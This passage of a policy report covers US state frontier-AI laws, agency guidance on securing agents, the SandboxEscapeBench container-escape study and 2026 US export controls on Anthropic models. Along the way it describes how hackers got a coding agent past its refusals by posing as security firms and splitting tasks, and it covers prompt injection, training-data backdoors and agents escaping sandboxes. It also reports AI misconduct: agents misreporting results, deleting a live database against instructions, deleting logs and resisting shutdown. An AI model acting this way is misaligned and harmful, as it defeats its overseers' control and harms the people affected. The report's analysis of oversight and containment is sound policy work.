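- how it reduces such risks, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
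- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York is slightly stricter and requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three laws sets a minimum for what the company must do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

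The law gives developers a reason to promise little, because they must publish their approach and then follow it. Suppose two developers run agents on their internal networks. One writes that its engineers review the agents' network permissions once a year. The other writes that automated monitors check every connection and that staff investigate each alert within the hour. Both satisfy the duty to publish, and either would break the law by missing a single check, but the second, more careful company is far more likely to miss one. However, customers, rivals and journalists can read the frameworks and embarrass a company that promises too little.

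The company also decides which outside standards to use, because its framework must cover how it incorporates national and international standards but no state names any. One candidate is TS 8200, an ISO/IEC specification on controlling AI systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that the specification requires control to be practically possible and the controller to be external to the system, but does not assume that the controller is human. On that reading, a second AI model that can stop the first might qualify.

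Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why.

No state requires a particular test of hacking skills or of anything else. But before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it made under its own framework, their results and the role outsiders played. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

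All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary, one reader objected that this rule encourages companies to avoid the subject. The summary's writer replied that the duty to publish frameworks and assessments limits how far they can avoid it. Both points seem right, because the duty applies to formal documents, but an executive can still decline to discuss the risks in an interview.

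### Summaries of risk from internal use

The state laws cover even models that no customer has used. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries go to the emergency management agencies in California and Illinois, and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The California Office of Emergency Services' web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers submit their summaries confidentially.

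In California, a developer may choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the agency in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency must also agree to the schedule.

The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn more generally in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has reason to skip it or do it badly. The framework requirement partly closes this gap, since a developer must describe how it assesses risk from internal use and then follow that description.

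An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose their assessments of internal models, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Under the final law, developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the agency, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

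### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents depends on one definition, which is identical in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and California's law. A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
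2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and significant risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

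This excludes many cyberattacks. If an agent on its own initiative shut down a hospital chain's billing system and caused $200 million in losses but hurt nobody, the attack would seem to fall outside the categories that require harm. Theft of a model's weights is also not reportable if nobody is physically injured, even though the thief could later use the model for any purpose.

Only the deception category covers events before anyone is harmed, and an event must meet all of its conditions. An agent that altered its activity logs to mislead its developer's monitors might meet the first condition, but one that acted dangerously in plain view might not, because it deceived nobody. The company would also have to conclude that the behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Whether this category covered the Hugging Face breach is disputed.

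Arnold and Llerena think the test puts the steps in the wrong order. A company may be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates, and incident reports exist to prompt such investigations. However, agents often circumvent minor restrictions, and a wider definition could overwhelm an emergency agency that has few AI specialists with reports of every odd event. For companies, a wider definition would add little work because the required reports are so short.

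Legislators chose the narrow definition knowingly. To answer opponents of SB 53, California's drafters limited some categories to events "that actually result in harm". New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also set very high thresholds, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it counted some events that only gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Those clauses would have suited containment failures fairly well, but the March 2026 amendments replaced them with California's definition.

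SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes property damage, even if no one is injured. The chapter protects employees responsible for managing the risk of these incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The wider definition affects which employees are protected, but not what the company must report.

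### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore can't delay reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

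The reports can be very brief. They give the date, why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the laws requires a follow-up report or a root-cause analysis like the one in the EU Code. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. State officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. New York also expressly allows its office to share summaries of internal risk, but the sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find this omission puzzling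 because the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. New York and Illinois also set a $1 million maximum for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The laws do not specify how to count violations when a company breaks its framework every day for a month, and the count could matter more than the maximum per violation. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a company whose servers an agent has damaged would have to rely on other law.

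Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue would therefore break the law by hiding an incident, but would face no civil penalty under those clauses.

### Where New York and Illinois go further

New York's new office can write regulations, which may be the most important difference among the states. It may consider requiring additional reports, including information after a critical safety incident. It could therefore ask for more detail without a new statute, although the definition of an incident would still limit which events trigger the duty to report. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must share the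 office's costs. Illinois has a similar requirement, and in both states a company that fails to file may owe $1,000 a day.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit report must cover any material departures from the law and the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California's legislature considered requiring audits from 2030 but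 dropped the requirement.

These audits test compliance, so an auditor can establish that a developer ran the network checks it promised but has no statutory standard for judging whether those checks were adequate. The audits are still better than trusting the company's own account, particularly for internal use, where outsiders have almost no other evidence.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for incident reports, internal-use summaries and transparency reports have no separate starting date, so they apply from that day. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later. During 2027, developers must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, most will use the framework they wrote for California.

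*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes an emerging common state model. Because the three laws share wording, developers do not have to meet three different sets of definitions, but an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two. Congress could replace all three laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

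### The four regimes compared

The table treats the EU's Act and Code together, though the Code is voluntary. The state penalties are those for large frontier developers.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
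| Testing | The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing; the Code makes cyber offence and loss of control compulsory subjects | No prescribed test; the developer describes its method and summarises its results at release | As California, with a description "in detail" | As California, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Internal use | The Act covers risks from development, but its reach over models that never go on sale is unclear | The developer describes its approach and sends confidential summaries, normally every three months | As California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | As New York |
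| Containment | The Code requires sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out | No standard; the developer describes how it manages models that circumvent oversight | As California | As California |
| Reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code; "without undue delay" under the Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As New York |
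| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each | As New York |

Few other governments have rules even this specific on incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has 105 entries on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 record a provision that imposes or recommends some form of duty, and 78 record that none exists. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance, but only two concern serious incidents.

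## Agency guidance on securing agents, November 2025 to May 2026

The American and European laws mostly let developers decide how to contain an agent. Between November 2025 and May 2026, cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies began to offer more technical advice, all of it voluntary. The period opened with a case of deliberate misuse, a risk that most of this advice does not address.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

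In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

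The hackers chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Containment rules would not have helped, just as they would not have helped against the thief in the bicycle shop example. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers.

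Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% estimate from the volume and pace of requests, so it measures effort and is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. The agent also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

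The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks, and that the hackers had used off-the-shelf tools which existing defences could detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The report also names no victims, so outsiders could not easily check its account. These objections cast more doubt on how new and autonomous the campaign was than on whether it happened.

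Congress reacted within two weeks. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange, a security company, to testify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported the letters. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious description than Anthropic's own. The committee had invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but its witness list for the 17 December hearing, in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), instead names Logan Graham, who led the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and it imposed no new duties.

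### What the United States asked about agents

On 8 January 2026, three weeks after the hearing, CAISI published its request for information on agent security. The request excludes cyber misuse and does not mention the espionage campaign, so it was probably not a response to Anthropic's report.

NIST asked about threats, security practices, assessment methods, limits on an agent's environment, and research and policy needs. The threats included attackers who manipulate an agent through the data it reads, backdoors planted in a model, and models that cause harm without having been tampered with. The bicycle shop's postage agent would be an example of the last.

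On containment, NIST asked how operators could technically restrict and monitor the environment an agent acts in, and how far they could undo the agent's unwanted actions. It also asked whether risks differ between agents used inside a company and those released to customers. None of the questions dealt specifically with capability evaluations.

More than 80 substantive responses arrived by March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Most respondents wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Respondents broadly agreed that the most serious threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. Some cited experiments in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences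 got past them more than 90% of the time.

For this reason, several respondents argued that at least one control outside the model must enforce limits by fixed rules. For example, a firewall that allows only three addresses blocks all others regardless of what the model has read. On this view, training a model not to misbehave does not count as containment.

Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that incident reporting has a problem because federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definitions suit an intruder who gets in without permission, but an agent may do damage using passwords its operator gave it.

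### Where the respondents differed

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues that an agent's risk depends heavily on how an organisation deploys it, so two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. It lists ten factors that affect risk, including the data an agent reads, its permissions, its isolation, and whether people can reverse its actions. A coding agent that takes requests only from trusted employees has fewer openings for attackers than a customer service agent that reads email and browses the web.

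They also wrote that agents may soon reach "cyberautonomy", the ability to keep running without any human in charge by earning money, paying for their own computing and evading attempts to shut them down. They asked CAISI to work out which abilities would make this possible and to study agents already running on open platforms. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also discussed resistance to shutdown in its response, and argued that solving such problems would make businesses and the public more willing to adopt agents.

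The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, focused on who gets access to strong cyber abilities and on what happens once an agent is running. Developers already reserve some abilities for vetted users, but each sets its own criteria, so a user approved by one company must be vetted again by the next. The foundation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a common system of credentials based on qualities such as expertise and internal controls. The proposal comes close to the subject of misuse, which NIST had excluded, although the foundation presented it as an answer to questions about agent security.

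It also proposed a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including attempts that a control had blocked. The bicycle shop could then report its agent's failed attempt to open the postal website, well before the agent found a way around the block. The American state laws require nothing similar. Many near-miss reports would be of little use, but some might reveal a pattern before it led to a breach.

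The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, published its views on 19 May, more than two months after the deadline for comments. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, presents security mainly as a way to speed up adoption, especially in federal agencies. It mentions an agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to.

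Their recommendations put more weight on the developer's own security than the CNAS response does. They are concerned about poisoned training data, and cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 13 billion parameters. They also worry about spies among developers' staff and attacks on data centres. To help companies defend themselves, they want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify that developers may share threat information without breaking antitrust law.

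Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance. ACT, an app developers' trade group, warned that rules written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a voluntary standard would stay voluntary for long. Courts could use it to measure reasonable care in negligence cases, government buyers could require it, and insurers could base their terms on it. The standard's choice of technical design could then favour whichever company already sells that design. Wallsten and Oh Lam see this danger most clearly in agent identity, where several firms are promoting their own systems.

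In May 2026, NIST published its own summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The summary reports that respondents widely agreed that agents pose new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards. The summary itself sets no standards. At the time, NIST was also running a separate project on the identity and authorisation of agents.

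### Advice from allied agencies and Singapore

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released more detailed guidance jointly with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is strict, given that the agencies also describe agents as increasingly common in critical infrastructure and defence.

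The guidance groups the dangers into excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability. These often occur together. In one example, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it wide access to the files on every device. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the employee has no authority to request it. In another example, which involves no attacker, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running follows its instructions literally and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

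The agencies recommend dozens of measures. Five of them also appear throughout the responses to NIST:

1. Least privilege: an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task, and loses that access when the task ends. The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every request, because an approval from the start of a job may no longer be appropriate an hour later.
2. Agent identity: each agent has its own cryptographic credentials, so its operator can tell which agent did what and can cut off one without stopping the rest.
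3. Logging: the operator records an agent's decisions, its use of tools and any changes in its privileges, and keeps the records where the agent cannot alter them.
4. Human approval: a person must agree before an agent does something costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
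5. Isolation: the operator keeps high-risk agents apart from other systems and from one another, so that a failure in one does not spread.

The bicycle shop had already limited its agent's access. A rule requiring approval for outgoing connections would have stopped the agent only if it also covered requests sent through the package server. Good logs would have shown the programmer what had happened, but only afterwards and only if she read them.

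More generally, human approval is limited by how much people can review. The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs are often long and repetitive. A reviewer who gets hundreds of requests a day may approve them all without looking closely. The hackers in Anthropic's report also required human approval before each major step. They were able to direct hours of work with a few minutes of review, perhaps because they decided on only a few large steps. An organisation that required approval for every connection would either slow its agents severely or end up with inattentive reviewers.

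Singapore had published its framework earlier, on 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first in the world designed specifically for AI agents. In the framework, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026), these measures include limits on what agents may do, human accountability at critical points, and controls throughout an agent's life.

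The authority revised the framework on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds company case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). The advice on automation bias is useful because human approval adds little protection if the reviewer approves everything.

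Singapore wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The allied guidance has a wider audience and labels each chapter as being for developers, vendors or operators. It advises developers to try agents in a sandbox before deploying them, to test how well the agents can evade security measures, and to vary the agents' tools and access during tests.

The guidance is of little use to a laboratory that wants to measure how well a new model can hack. The laboratory cannot run such a test and also follow the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It would need to know how strong the sandbox must be, which outside connections are acceptable, and who must monitor the test. Most of the advice is based on the assumption that the danger begins only after testing, when the agent starts real work.

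### How well containers hold an agent

How well isolation contains an agent depends on the type an organisation chooses. Many developers use containers, a lightweight form of sandbox that gives a program its own view of files and processes. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can undermine all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it a stronger barrier. For this reason, Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers.

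In March 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI published *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), which tests whether models can get out of containers. The researchers placed a container inside a virtual machine and hid a short text, called a flag, just outside the container. They told the agent inside that it was in a container and had to get out. It succeeded only if it submitted the exact text of the flag. An agent that escaped the container was still separated from the researchers' own computers by the virtual machine.

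The benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs individual containers, and six the kernel. Experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 based on how long a specialist would need. The agents got no hints about which weakness was present, except in a separate experiment.

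The first round covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model tried each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The strongest models did well on the two easiest levels, which mostly involved the kind of careless settings found in real systems. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and never at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

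GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but succeeded only 27% of the time. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It also stopped trying in 92% of its failed attempts, so part of the difference may come from reluctance. Anyone who uses such scores to judge a sandbox should find out whether a low score reflects weak skills or reluctance, because a model that gives up in one test may persist in another.

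Marchand and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once, including those at the hardest levels. They compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which probably means that the older model solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Mythos had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times as many as Opus 4.5. In all 14 of Mythos's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent damaged it. In practice, such a crash should alert the operator if somebody is monitoring.

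These results measure the agents' ability to escape under favourable conditions. The researchers planted the weaknesses, told the agents to escape, and used no monitoring that might have caught the attempts. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often an agent would try to leave a well-maintained container during ordinary work. It also did not test escapes from the virtual machine itself through flaws in the software that runs it.

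Even so, the results give regulators reason to be specific. A badly configured container that a model can escape for a dollar would satisfy a rule that requires only "a sandbox". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already advises that containers alone are generally not a strong security boundary, and recommends at least a virtual machine with a container inside it. Regulators could adopt that advice in a containment standard and also require correct settings and timely security updates.

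It would also need to specify how to test the barrier. Success rates rose steadily as agents got more tokens, so a sandbox that holds during a short test may fail in a longer one. A developer would have to repeat the test for each stronger model, with at least as many tokens as the model will have in use. Testing a fixed set of known weaknesses would not be enough, because during development models found four ways to the flag that the researchers had not planned, some of them through unchanged default settings. A busy product team would probably leave similar gaps, since even specialists in containment did.

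A perfect score on SandboxEscapeBench would not show that an agent is fully contained either, because the benchmark measures only whether the agent can get out of its container. Its agents had internet access from the start, and using it did not count as an escape. A standard would therefore also have to cover permitted connections, the route that both the bicycle shop's agent and AISI's own agents in July 2026 took.

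## Pre-release testing and export controls in the United States, April to August 2026

While standards bodies were still collecting advice on agents, the US government became directly involved in the release of new models. In the spring of 2026 it expanded voluntary testing. In June the Commerce Department went much further, using export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Officials were mainly worried about cyber misuse, and none of these measures is known to have set rules for keeping an agent inside a test environment.

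### Claude Mythos Preview and the first official reactions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human help, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Largely because of these abilities, Anthropic gave access only to the defenders in Project Glasswing, although its scaling policy did not require this.

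For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using a model widely inside the company, to check that an early version would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic also let outside groups, including government bodies, test the model for cyber and loss-of-control risks.

In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox. It got further than the testers probably expected. *How scary is Claude Mythos* reports that an Anthropic researcher received an email from the model, which was not supposed to have internet access. Like the agents in SandboxEscapeBench, the model was following an instruction, so this does not show that it would try to escape without being told to. The episode is also evidence that the sandbox was not secure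 enough.

Officials reacted first to the danger to banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Adaptive Security, a company that sells security training. By early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its first ideas for oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. These plans were a marked change for an administration that had revoked President Biden's reporting rule on its first day.

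On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test powerful models through CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements that gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The May agreements reduced the gap in coverage by adding three developers.

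Testing has little force as a rule unless the results have consequences. CAISI can assess these models and has examined what they can do without their safeguards. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that no published standard links CAISI's findings to restrictions. Neither developers nor anyone else could look up which result would delay a model's release.

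### What Executive Order 14409 does

On 21 May, the White House postponed signing an executive order, and President Trump signed it on 2 June. A draft had proposed that developers give the government 90 days to review their models. The final version reduced this to 30 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The order's central provisions concern models with strong cyber abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify but must consult other officials, including the head of CISA. NIST is only consulted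 on the scheme's design, although its centre had been testing models for the government.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the threshold, and it may keep the test tasks from helping attackers. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company without access to the benchmark cannot reliably work out for itself whether its next model is covered.

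The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose trusted partners for early access. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. For example, if a company planned to release a model to a group of electricity companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, government testers could start on 1 September. The order would give them no power to stop the October release, even if they found something alarming.

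The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for the flaws that these models find, working with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes should go out first. Without coordination, several companies' agents could report the same flaw to a small team of programmers while a worse one waited. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

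The order told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer, but it created no new crimes. The order expressly includes the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. This would cover the thief in the bicycle shop example, but it fits much less well when a developer's agent breaks into a system without being asked.

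The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only that section. A later clause preserves the powers other laws give government departments, and another prevents companies from using the order to sue the government. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under a different law without contradicting the order's text, and it did so ten days later.

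The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the voluntary design. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also become attractive targets because they would hold sensitive details about the most capable models. The Biden order required developers to report test results but did not give the government access to the models themselves. Trump's order allows agencies that access only if the developer agrees.

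### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

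The severity of the bypass is still in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the government's letter, described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a more worrying result than the first statement suggested.

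Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome and ran the tests itself, but others seem to have shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

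The administration's account is quite different. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only after it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic complained in its statement that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Outsiders can't settle who was right about the danger without the Amazon report.

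The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model in any country, even the United States. Bloomberg News (2026) reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter did cite a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

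Another possible reason is that officials feared a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer mentions a report of this fear, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking for an American address would not have been enough, because people living in the United States also counted as foreign nationals unless they were citizens or permanent residents. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws and American citizens, whom the letter did not restrict.

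### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

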